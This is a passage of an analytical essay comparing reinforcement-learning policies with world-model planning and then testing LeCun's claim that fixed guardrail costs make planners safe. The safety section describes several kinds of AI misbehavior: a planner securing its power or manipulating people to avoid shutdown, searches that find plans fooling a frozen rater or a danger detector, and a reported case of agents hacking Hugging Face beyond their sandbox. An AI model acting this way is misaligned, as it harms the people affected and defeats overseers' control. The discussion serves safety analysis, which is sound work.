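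Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play instead of that practice. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 new worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation policy based on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which learned from about 100 times as much video, seldom got beyond making sticks.

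To isolate the effect of RL, Hafner and colleagues compared the finished agent with the same agent before it practiced inside its world model, when it only imitated people. The practice made it more successful and faster, and success improved more on the harder items. The result shows that RL can improve on imitation, but it doesn't show that RL beats planning, because they didn't compare the agent with a planner that used the same world model.

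During the tests, Dreamer 4 also received a fixed series of prompts for the intermediate steps of the task, such as gathering materials and making tools, so like V-JEPA 2-AC, it didn't have to find those steps itself.

### Legged robots

Walking robots went through a similar change, though the evidence is less controlled. In 2018, researchers at MIT used MPC to make their four-legged Cheetah 3 trot and gallop. To keep the calculation fast enough, they modeled the robot as a single rigid body pushed by its feet. A year later, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained policies in simulation for another four-legged robot, ANYmal, which ran 25% faster than its previous record. Song and colleagues count walking over difficult terrain among RL's exceptional achievements.

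In 2025, the RAI Institute used RL to make Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot run at 5.2 meters per second, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller. The standard controller was built to be dependable at customers' sites rather than to set records, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

Some developers have combined the two instead. In 2024, Boston Dynamics described a version of Spot's controller in which an RL policy adjusts the settings of an MPC controller. In Deep Tracking Control, which ETH Zurich researchers published the same year, a planner chooses where the feet should land and an RL policy learns to put them there. The planner chooses a route across gaps and stepping stones, where a small mistake in placement means a fall, and the policy handles slips and other disturbances. The policy controls the robot's movements all the time, not only when a plan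 fails.

### Robot arms

For robots that handle objects, the main alternative to a planner is a policy trained by imitation. Contact between a gripper and an object is hard to simulate, but people can record demonstrations by steering the robot.

Maes and colleagues trained several planners and a goal-conditioned imitation policy on the same expert recordings. The imitation policy solved 75% of the block-pushing problems, well behind the planners that used DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. It solved 84% of the problems where a simulated arm moves a cube, just behind DINO-WM's planner and ahead of LeWorldModel's. Planning had no consistent advantage on the cube task, even though it used far more computation per action.

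The planners were also fragile. In a harder version of block pushing, changing the background color reduced LeWorldModel's success rate from 50.8% to 6%. The encoder had not been trained on the new color, and the planner depends on the encoder for both its starting state and its goal.

*V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can use the same kind of representation as a planner. The system adds two networks to a frozen encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the encoder V-JEPA 2-AC uses. A predictor reads the current images and an instruction such as "clean up the table" and predicts the representation of future images. An action network uses the predictor's internal state to generate a short series of movements. The action network learns by imitating demonstrations, and the robot doesn't search over possible actions.

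This policy solved 97.3% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and 79.3% in LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, wording and other conditions. When Zhang and colleagues pretrained the predictor on captioned Droid videos without action data, success on LIBERO-Plus rose to 91.5%. Removing the prediction objective lowered the scores on both benchmarks, so learning to predict improved the policy even though it never plans.

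On a real two-armed robot, the extra video training raised the success rate from 55% to 75% at clearing a table and from 35% to 85% at placing saucers in a rack, with 20 trials for each task. PRTS, a larger policy that had also learned from robot actions, reached 100% and 95%. V-JEPA Policy computed a series of movements in 0.18 seconds, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to compute a single movement. But Zhang and colleagues didn't run these two systems on the same tasks. Their policy also needed demonstrations of each task, while V-JEPA 2-AC needed only goal images.

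Cosmos Policy can act with or without planning. In January 2026, Moo Jin Kim and colleagues adapted Cosmos-Predict2, a video-generation model, to produce robot actions, the images that should follow them and an estimate of how well the attempt will go. The robot can carry out the first actions the model proposes, or the model can generate several proposals, predict the outcome of each and choose the one with the highest estimate. Kim and colleagues found that this planning raised success on difficult real-world tasks after the system had improved its predictions and estimates by learning from its own attempts. The search is much smaller than in most JEPA planners because a trained policy proposes all the candidates.

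LaLa-World also turned its world model into a policy, which performed about as well as the paper's version of Cosmos Policy on two simulated benchmarks and was up to 5.5 times faster. The policy started from the same trained model that had outperformed other JEPA planners, so a good world model can be a starting point for either method.

### What decides the outcome

RL does best when it is easy to run many practice trials and the simulator is close enough to reality. The simulator doesn't have to match exactly, because developers can vary drag, thrust or friction during training until the policy works across the whole range. A planner could also test each plan under many versions of the physics, but it would have to repeat that work at every step.

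Where nobody can write a good simulator, a learned world model may be able to serve as one. People playing inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model trained on 2,541 hours of recordings. When only 100 of those hours included the players' actions, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when all of them did. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in a player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. A policy trained in the model can learn to exploit such errors, just as a planner can.

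The RL successes in racing and walking also involve tasks that stay the same long enough to train for. Romero and colleagues trained a new policy for every track. Retraining is a minor problem if it takes 20 minutes and the organizers announce the track a day ahead, but a household robot may get a new request every few minutes.

Planning doesn't guarantee flexibility either. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a game like Pac-Man and tested it in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped only slightly. Even with a perfect simulator, the agent did much worse than one trained on the new mazes. Sobal and colleagues' planner, which minimized the distance to a given goal, did well in unfamiliar mazes. MuZero's search instead relied on a critic and a policy trained on the old mazes, and a correct model couldn't make up for their errors in the new ones.

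Planning can take too long per action to be usable, however good the plans are. Dreamer 4's world model of Minecraft generates about 21 frames per second on one high-end processor. A search with 45,000 predictions, the number in Maes and colleagues' tests, would take about 36 minutes if the model made them one after another, but the agent has to act 20 times per second. Running many predictions at once would help, but hardly enough. Training in imagination also needs many predictions, but developers can spread them over hundreds of processors before the agent has to act.

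A learned critic makes a short search more useful if the critic is accurate for the actions the search considers. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with one that tried all moves evenly, including moves the policy would never choose. Performance fell sharply, even with a perfect simulator, because the critic misjudged the unfamiliar moves. In Sokoban, the agent would have done better without search.

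TD-MPC2 has a similar weakness when it can't act during training. Trained only on Maes and colleagues' expert recordings, it solved 12% of the block-pushing problems and 4% of the cube problems. They suspect that its planner chose actions unlike any in the recordings, and that the predictor got the results of those actions wrong. When TD-MPC2 can act during training, it learns what such actions really do. Song and colleagues, the LaLa-World team, also planned with the world models from TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which solved only 17.7% and 30.2% of the tasks, far fewer than DINO-WM. But they had trained all of these models without rewards, so the low scores aren't evidence against RL.

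None of these experiments compares search with training in imagination on the same learned world model, with a good critic and equal computation for both. The drone planners had no critic, MR.Q did not use its learned model for search, and Dreamer 4 was not compared with a planner. The results show that a policy can match or beat a planner on a fixed task with plenty of practice, but they don't show which method would do better if both had equally good models and faced a stream of new tasks.

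## Does the success of language models trained by reinforcement learning count against planning first?

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are large language models. Developers train them first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then with reinforcement learning (RL). As agents, they write code, run it, read the results and decide what to do next. Their developers haven't described a separate world model in them, or a planner that searches one. Someone who had followed LeCun's advice to abandon RL for model-predictive control (MPC) would not have built them.

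*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organization METR, measures task length by the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the length that models could complete with a 50% success rate was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on AI research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

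Models have also solved famous open problems. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic puzzle 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

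Outsiders know little about how the strongest systems work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI released a broad set of mathematical results in October without disclosing the model's architecture, training or failure rate. The system could include a form of search that nobody has described.

### Rewards from automatic checks

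Much of the progress in coding and mathematics comes from RL with verifiable rewards, in which a computer program decides whether an answer is right. A common version works like this:

1. Sample: give the model a problem and have it write several answers, including its reasoning. The model picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. Check: run the code against a set of tests, compare the final number with the known solution, or pass the proof to Lean. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
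3. Compare: subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. Reinforce: adjust the network's weights so that the words in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.
5. Repeat with new problems.

For a problem x and k answers y(1), …, y(k) with rewards r(1), …, r(k), the weights move in the direction

Σ A(i) · ∇ log π( y(i) | x ), where A(i) = r(i) − average reward

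Here π( y(i) | x ) is the probability that the model writes answer y(i). Suppose two of eight answers pass. The average reward is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for each answer that passes and −0.25 for each one that fails. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The group average is the baseline, so this version doesn't need a critic.

In reinforcement learning, a language model receives a single number as its reward for a whole answer, which can be thousands of words long or involve several hours of commands and file edits. This signal is enough only because the model starts with a reasonable chance of success. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 words has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of writing a particular 20-word answer, so it would practically never earn a reward. If pretraining on text raises the chance of a correct answer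 to 1 in 100, a group of 64 answers contains at least one success 47% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, only about one group in 15,600 would.

Language models are trained much as LeCun's cake analogy describes, with prediction supplying most of the knowledge and RL coming last, so their success is good evidence for that view of learning. It is also evidence against his later advice, because RL trains the policy in these models, and he doesn't recommend using it for that.

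### LeCun's reply

LeCun doesn't regard these systems as counterexamples. On the slide that contrasts action prediction with planning, he says agents based on language models have "no reasoning, no way to imagine the effect of actions". In *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Annelies Gamble, an investor in his company, he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks manipulating symbols is a large part of reasoning.

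In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, covered by The Decoder, LeCun said he doesn't expect this success to extend to the physical world, because a language model can assign a probability to every word in its dictionary, but nobody can list every possible next moment of a video. Brown replied that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that he sees no sign of progress leveling off. When Elon Musk said the Riemann proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun answered that there are still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere and no robots that come close to an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

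His claim that these agents don't reason has not held up. His own slides list winning the International Mathematical Olympiad among the things AI can do, and proving the Riemann hypothesis takes more reasoning than that. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he argued that a language model uses a fixed number of computational steps, whereas reasoning takes as many as the problem requires. The number is fixed for each word, but a model can write more words when a problem is harder. He told Gamble that such written reasoning is a very inefficient workaround, which may be true but is a much weaker objection.

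He also told Gamble that language models can't really search for an answer. Anthropic described a counterexample in August 2026. A research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude first tried 650 ideas that didn't work. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

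This was a search, but not MPC, because Claude tested its ideas by carrying out the calculations. A failed calculation takes little time and damages nothing, so Claude could fail thousands of times. LeCun's case for planning is stronger where real trials are slow or dangerous.

His argument is stronger when he treats checkable problems as a special case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is harder to use for such work because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm.

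But checkability doesn't fully explain which tasks these models do well. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, although code is usually easy to test. The range of work they can do is also growing quickly. Their success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in seven months.

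LeCun's claim about the physical world has mostly held, since no robot can yet clear a dinner table in an arbitrary home. But this doesn't show that planning would do better. A robot planning with V-JEPA 2-AC could move a cup only after people had chosen images of the intermediate stages, while an RL policy with continuous controls outraced champion drone pilots. Drone racing and theorem proving have little in common except that practice is easy to repeat and a program can score it. These two conditions seem to matter more to RL's success than whether the data consists of symbols.

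LaLa-World, which Song and colleagues built from a small language model, can plan from images. LeCun therefore exaggerated in July 2026 when he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

Much of LeCun's criticism is about training data. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a typical language model. Like his earlier arguments about trials and information, this supports learning from video but gives no reason to plan.

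### Does a general agent need a world model?

LeCun's slide implies that an agent that maps states directly to actions has no world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is impossible for an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state in full, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
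- The agent's policy takes a goal as an input and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances.
- A goal can require up to n sub-goals in sequence, and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer".
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. An observer who only watches how the agent responds to different goals can then compute an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

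|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2 · P · (1 − P) / [ (n − 1) · (1 − δ) ] )

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip, so that a move to the right from cell 2 succeeds 80% of the time. The observer asks the robot to make the move 100 times and to achieve either at most k successes or more than k, signaling its choice with its first action. If k is 60, a capable robot will choose "more than 60", and if k is 95, it will choose "at most 95". By varying k, the observer finds that the robot switches at around 80, which reveals the probability that the move succeeds.

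With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.06 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment. The result doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

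They also tested the method on agents that broke the last assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered world models still had low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Language models don't fit the original assumptions, because they choose words at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents. Cifuentes shows that the result still holds when an agent acts randomly, provided its chance of success is always more than half of the best possible. It might not have held, since some randomized algorithms solve a problem with less insight into its structure than a deterministic one needs. He also proves that the theorem holds with far fewer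 goals.

No one has shown that a language model meets even these conditions. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks that a model completes half the time on average, whereas the theorem requires a minimum success rate on each goal in a large family. The theorem makes it plausible that a highly capable agent has implicit knowledge of what its actions do, but it doesn't prove this for Claude or GPT.

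Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. In principle, a Q-learner with a separate table for every goal could satisfy the theorem without ever predicting a state, and an observer could still work out the rules of the corridor from its actions.

The result therefore supports part of each side's case. Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun proposes, because a general agent has to learn a world model anyway. But if capable agents learn world models as a by-product of pursuing many goals, developers may not have to build them separately.

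### Plans inside a model-free network

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by model-free RL over 250 million steps. It has no built-in world model or search procedure, but it has a memory and runs its layers three times before each move.

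Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They first trained simple linear classifiers on the network's internal state. For each square on the board, the classifiers could predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as if the agent were using the time to improve its plan.

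The researchers then changed the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal state to represent the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in only 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. The internal plans therefore help cause the agent's actions.

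*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of the same type represented moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles to gain time for computation, and training had rewarded this habit.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm. The network stores its plan in grids of numbers laid out like the board, with separate grids for each direction of movement. A high number in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will move right. The plan develops as follows:

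1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. At an obstacle, it produces a negative number, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps.
4. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights that extend the paths encode how each move changes a position, so they amount to part of a world model. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values in the 59 grids that hold paths, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network could then solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

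RL can therefore teach a network to search, which fits the view of Silver and his co-authors that planning can develop as a way to get reward. But LeCun most values being able to give a planner a new task by editing its cost function, and nobody can do that here because the goal is part of the network's weights.

Sokoban is also an unusually good place to find such a planner, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In language models, the best evidence is for much shorter plans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyming word before writing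 the line that led up to it. When they changed that choice inside the network, the model wrote a different line.

### Reasoning in words

A language model's written reasoning often looks like planning. Suppose an agent asked to upgrade a software library writes, "This might break the login page, so I'll run the tests first." The sentence predicts a consequence, and the prediction affects the next action.

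A planner in LeCun's sense would predict and score the result of every command it considered. A language model can do the same in words, but it doesn't have to. It may consider only one option, fail to use an earlier prediction, or settle on one action in its reasoning and then take another. RL reinforces whatever reasoning led to successful answers, whether or not it was a thorough search.

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that written reasoning and repeated attempts can help but don't guarantee a sound search or a plan that meets unfamiliar constraints. Separate planners, simulators and checkers can partly make up for this.

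Some agents organize their reasoning as a tree and explore several branches. *Lookahead-R* (2026) criticizes well-known versions because they mostly simulate further reasoning steps rather than the results of using a tool. A tree of thoughts about a web service can look convincing even if the service is offline. Lookahead-R instead trains a small model to predict whether a tool call will succeed, how long it will take and how useful the result will be.

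### Language agents with a world model

Other researchers have given language agents a world model of their environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict an agent's next observation from its instructions, the history so far and its latest action. If the action is a terminal command, for example, the model predicts what the computer will print. The training data covers seven kinds of environment, including web search and operating systems. The model meets the usual definition of a world model, but it predicts the full text instead of an abstract representation. In his slides, LeCun accepts full prediction for text but rejects it for video.

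An agent can also use the same language model to act and to predict. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) keeps a written account of a game's rules. It uses these rules to predict, in words, the next state and reward for each possible move, and compares these predictions before it chooses. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes another agent, Imagine-then-Plan, which decides how many steps ahead to look in each situation.

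Predictions are most useful when real actions are hard to undo. WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to predict the result of each possible click on a website. In tests on copies of real sites, it did better than agents that acted without such predictions. It was competitive with a tree search that tried out the clicks, and was four to five times more efficient.

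Searching with a large language model still takes a lot of computation. *GATS* (2026) calculates that the number of calls grows with the number of options the agent considers times the number of steps it looks ahead. With 50 options and 10 steps, the agent may need 500 calls to plan once, which takes about 17 minutes at two seconds per call. GATS first tries models that need less computation, including one that counts what followed the same action in the past, and uses the language model only when their confidence is low.

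Over many steps, a language model can also accumulate errors about what its actions have done, much as small errors accumulate in a rollout. The system in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) therefore adds a small, separately trained world model, which drafts a short outline of the plan for the language model to work from. Developers can test the small model's predictions against recorded outcomes more easily than they can check assumptions scattered through a language model's reasoning, but the small model has a narrower understanding of language.

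A language model can also replace the search algorithm in a JEPA-style planner. Song and colleagues had a language model propose sequences of robot actions in words. LaLa-World predicted the outcome of each sequence and returned a score, which the language model used to revise its proposals without access to the predicted states. This took about a hundredth as many rollouts as the cross-entropy method, but the results could still be improved on tasks that require precise control.

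## Can limits written into the objective keep a planner safe?

LeCun also recommends planning because he thinks it would make AI safer. Crest Africa quotes his reply to Hinton, who had warned that people need to build something like maternal instincts into AI. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. His examples of guardrails range from "don't run people over" to empathy and submission to humans.

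### The argument step by step

1. A planner acts only to reduce its cost, and it knows its own cost function, as Dawid and LeCun (2023) note in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*.
2. Some terms of the cost are guardrails that training can't alter. In his 2024 lecture, LeCun applied them to every state in the predicted trajectory and at every level of a hierarchical plan. An agent on its way to Paris would have to respect them both when it picks an airport and when it walks down to the street.
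3. A plan that breaks a guardrail therefore gets a high cost, and the agent chooses another plan.

LeCun concludes that such a system would be safe by design. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted it with language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning for safety. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that fine-tuning can prepare a model for common questions, but that there will always be others it doesn't cover. He was talking about nonsensical answers, but the point applies equally to harmful ones.

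Another of his arguments is much weaker. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n words is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each word has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer is entirely correct is 37% at 100 words and 0.004% at 1,000. LeCun concluded in 2024 that language models can't be made controllable without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model never recovers from one, whereas language models now write long, correct proofs and fix their own errors as they go. A planner's rollout is also a chain of predictions, so the same formula would count against planners.

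The third step of the safety argument needs the most scrutiny, because a high cost doesn't always stop a planner from choosing a plan.

### A cost or a constraint?

LeCun writes in his 2026 slides that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", but he labels them "guardrail costs" in the diagrams. A hard constraint rules out any plan that violates it, while a planner weighs a cost against other things.

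Suppose a delivery robot can wait for a pedestrian or cut in front of her. Cutting in gains 10 points on the task but breaks a guardrail, which carries a penalty of 8 points.

| Plan | Task gain | Guardrail cost | If the planner adds the two | If the guardrail is a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | Chosen |
| Cut in front | 10 | 8 | 2, so chosen | Forbidden |

With a guardrail cost of 100, the robot would wait, but it would still cut in for a delivery worth 101. A very high cost works like a constraint only if a plan's predicted gain is limited. In LeCun's design, part of the total cost comes from a trained critic, which could wrongly predict an enormous gain.

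The design also doesn't make the guardrails fully immutable. Their terms are fixed, but the configurator sets the weight of each term in the total. If it halves the weight of this guardrail, the cost of 8 counts as 4. To prevent this, designers would have to fix the guardrails' weights too, or at least set a minimum.

When outcomes are uncertain, LeCun says the planner can plan for either the average case or the worst case. Suppose the pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping forward, which would cause a collision with a penalty of 100. A plan that gains 10 would then come out 5 ahead on average but lose 90 in the worst case, so the robot would go if it planned for the average and wait if it planned for the worst. If the worst case includes everything that could conceivably happen, though, the robot would never leave the depot.

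Engineers often compromise by limiting the probability of a violation. But if a robot makes ten trips a day, even a limit of 0.1% per trip allows a 97% chance of at least one violation in a year, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A hard constraint can also leave the planner with no permitted plan. If a child runs out so close to the robot that neither braking nor swerving can keep the required distance, every option is forbidden. Engineers usually handle this by turning the constraint back into a penalty in such emergencies. The planner may then violate the limit, but the penalty is so large that the robot at least brakes as hard as it can.

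### What constrained MPC can guarantee

Control theorists have long known how to make model-predictive control (MPC) respect hard constraints. For a wheeled robot that must stay half a meter away from people, the method works like this:

1. Choose a backup action that is safe for as long as necessary, such as standing still.
2. Accept only plans that keep the distance at every step and end with the robot standing still at a safe distance.
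3. Carry out the first action of the plan.
4. Search for a new plan. If the search doesn't find one, continue with the old plan.

If the model is exact, the robot never runs out of safe plans. The rest of the old plan is still safe after the first action, and the robot can extend it by standing still for one more step. A bad search makes the robot slower but doesn't break this guarantee. The robot does need a safe backup, which is harder to find for a drone than for a robot on wheels. The model also has to cover how quickly people might walk toward the robot.

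An inexact model requires a safety margin. The planner has to add to the half meter the largest error that can build up along the rollout. With a new error of up to e = 2 centimeters per step, and existing errors multiplied by up to L at each step, the extra margin is:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.0 | 0.20 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.1 | 0.32 m | 23.3 m |

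A robot that needs a margin of 23 meters can't plan a route through a building. Control theorists solve this with tube MPC, in which a second, simpler controller steers the robot back toward its plan whenever it drifts. If that controller reduces the effective L to 0.9, the margin never exceeds 20 centimeters, however long the plan is.

The proof covers every combination of errors up to e, but not larger errors. It also requires designers to define the danger in terms of variables the model predicts. A chemical plant meets this condition fairly well, since its dangers mostly involve temperatures and pressures. "Don't run people over" can be expressed roughly through positions and speeds, but nobody has a formula for empathy or submission to humans.

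### Guardrails in a learned latent space

A world model learned from video meets neither condition well. Developers can measure a neural network's average error on test recordings, but a low average doesn't rule out a large error in a situation the recordings don't contain. Researchers can prove an upper limit on the error for some networks, but for large networks that limit is usually too loose to be useful.

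Even a tight limit would apply to distances in latent space, not to meters. LeWorldModel represents a scene with 192 numbers, and none of them is labeled as the distance to the nearest person. Someone would have to train a detector to flag dangerous latent states, and the planner would then reject any plan that includes a flagged state.

If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent state, no detector that reads that state can tell them apart. JEPAs leave out details by design, and training them to predict doesn't teach them which details are dangerous to leave out. The gripper angle that LeWorldModel partly lost would matter a lot if the gripper held a knife. The higher levels of a hierarchical planner keep even less detail. A guardrail at a high level might miss a person behind a door, and the low-level planner might not look far enough ahead to stop in time.

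A planner that searches through many plans can also find dangerous ones that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one dangerous plan in 1,000, and the search comes across 3,000 dangerous plans that would otherwise score well. On average, three get past the detector. If any of them scores better than the best safe plan, the planner will choose a dangerous one. This is model exploitation, and making the guardrail a hard constraint doesn't prevent it, because the detector doesn't flag the plan as a violation.

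An immutable guardrail can also fail if the encoder keeps learning. After more training, the same 192 numbers may describe a different scene, so a detector that was accurate last month could misread them. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests making the upper levels of LeCun's world model learn so slowly that they are practically fixed within each version of the AI, perhaps changing little over five years. This would help with the problem, though its main purpose is to give people time to adjust to how the AI represents the world. It would also reduce some of the quick adaptation that LeCun wants from his agents.

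### What should the fixed cost contain?

Even with a perfect detector, someone has to decide what it should detect. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that LeCun's position paper leaves this problem unsolved. The paper describes the intrinsic cost only briefly, suggesting drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying people's company and praise.

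Byrnes thinks the hunger, pain and curiosity drives would work against human control. If a robot's objective penalizes a low battery, and its world model predicts that people might not recharge it, then plans that secure its own power supply will score well. These plans could include manipulating people. Removing the hunger penalty wouldn't solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell is easier to reach if the agent stays switched on and has plenty of resources. Many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

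Byrnes also tried to turn the suggested social drives into a working design. People would rate video frames on whether the humans nearby are happy, praising the robot or in pain. A network would learn to predict these ratings, and its frozen weights would become part of the intrinsic cost. An AI with this design could score almost perfectly by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin so that they praised it all day.

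Byrnes doesn't claim that this exact outcome is likely. He argues that two networks, the frozen rater and the critic that predicts future ratings, would have to score situations unlike any in their training. The planner would search for exactly those situations that one of them scores too highly.

In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive latent states from the world model, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen rater more reliable but thought both problems would remain. It could also make the ratings harder to collect, because people would have to understand what the latent states mean before labeling them good or bad.

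Readers familiar with LeCun's public debates say his approach is to build safeguards, see how they fail and improve them, as engineers did with cars and planes. His 2022 paper doesn't present its list of drives as complete. Byrnes accepts that a solution probably exists, because people are often kind and something in the brain must make them so. He guesses that the brain's version would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He wants researchers to find them before learning to build a powerful planner, so that they will know how to make it care about people.

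Trial and error works best when failures are small and easy to notice. LeCun thinks recent failures have been both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing them. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

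He may be right about the sandboxes, but he also told Forlini that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, which is what he promises a planner will do. An agent that faithfully pursues its objective is only as safe as the objective and the limits on it. A sandbox is a far simpler limit than empathy. If a leading AI company can't get a sandbox right, it is hard to be confident that developers will write good guardrails on the first few attempts.

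### Searching for flaws in the rater

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected in 2022 to the whole idea of an agent that looks for the plan with the highest rating. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's judgment of how hard he works. The second child gains by fooling her. Turner argued that an agent built to find highly rated plans is like the second child, because a plan that fools the rater is as good to it as one that deserves its rating. He was about 95% confident that developers won't manage to train a rater that can withstand an equally intelligent AI's search for highly rated plans.

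LeCun's planner has the structure Turner describes. It proposes plans, rates their predicted outcomes and keeps the best. A simple gradient search is enough to cause the problem, without any intention to deceive, as in Liu and colleagues' maze.

A hard search does no harm if the rater is exact. A Go program can search for a winning move for any length of time, because the rules define winning precisely. The objection applies when the rating is an estimate of something that people can't define exactly.

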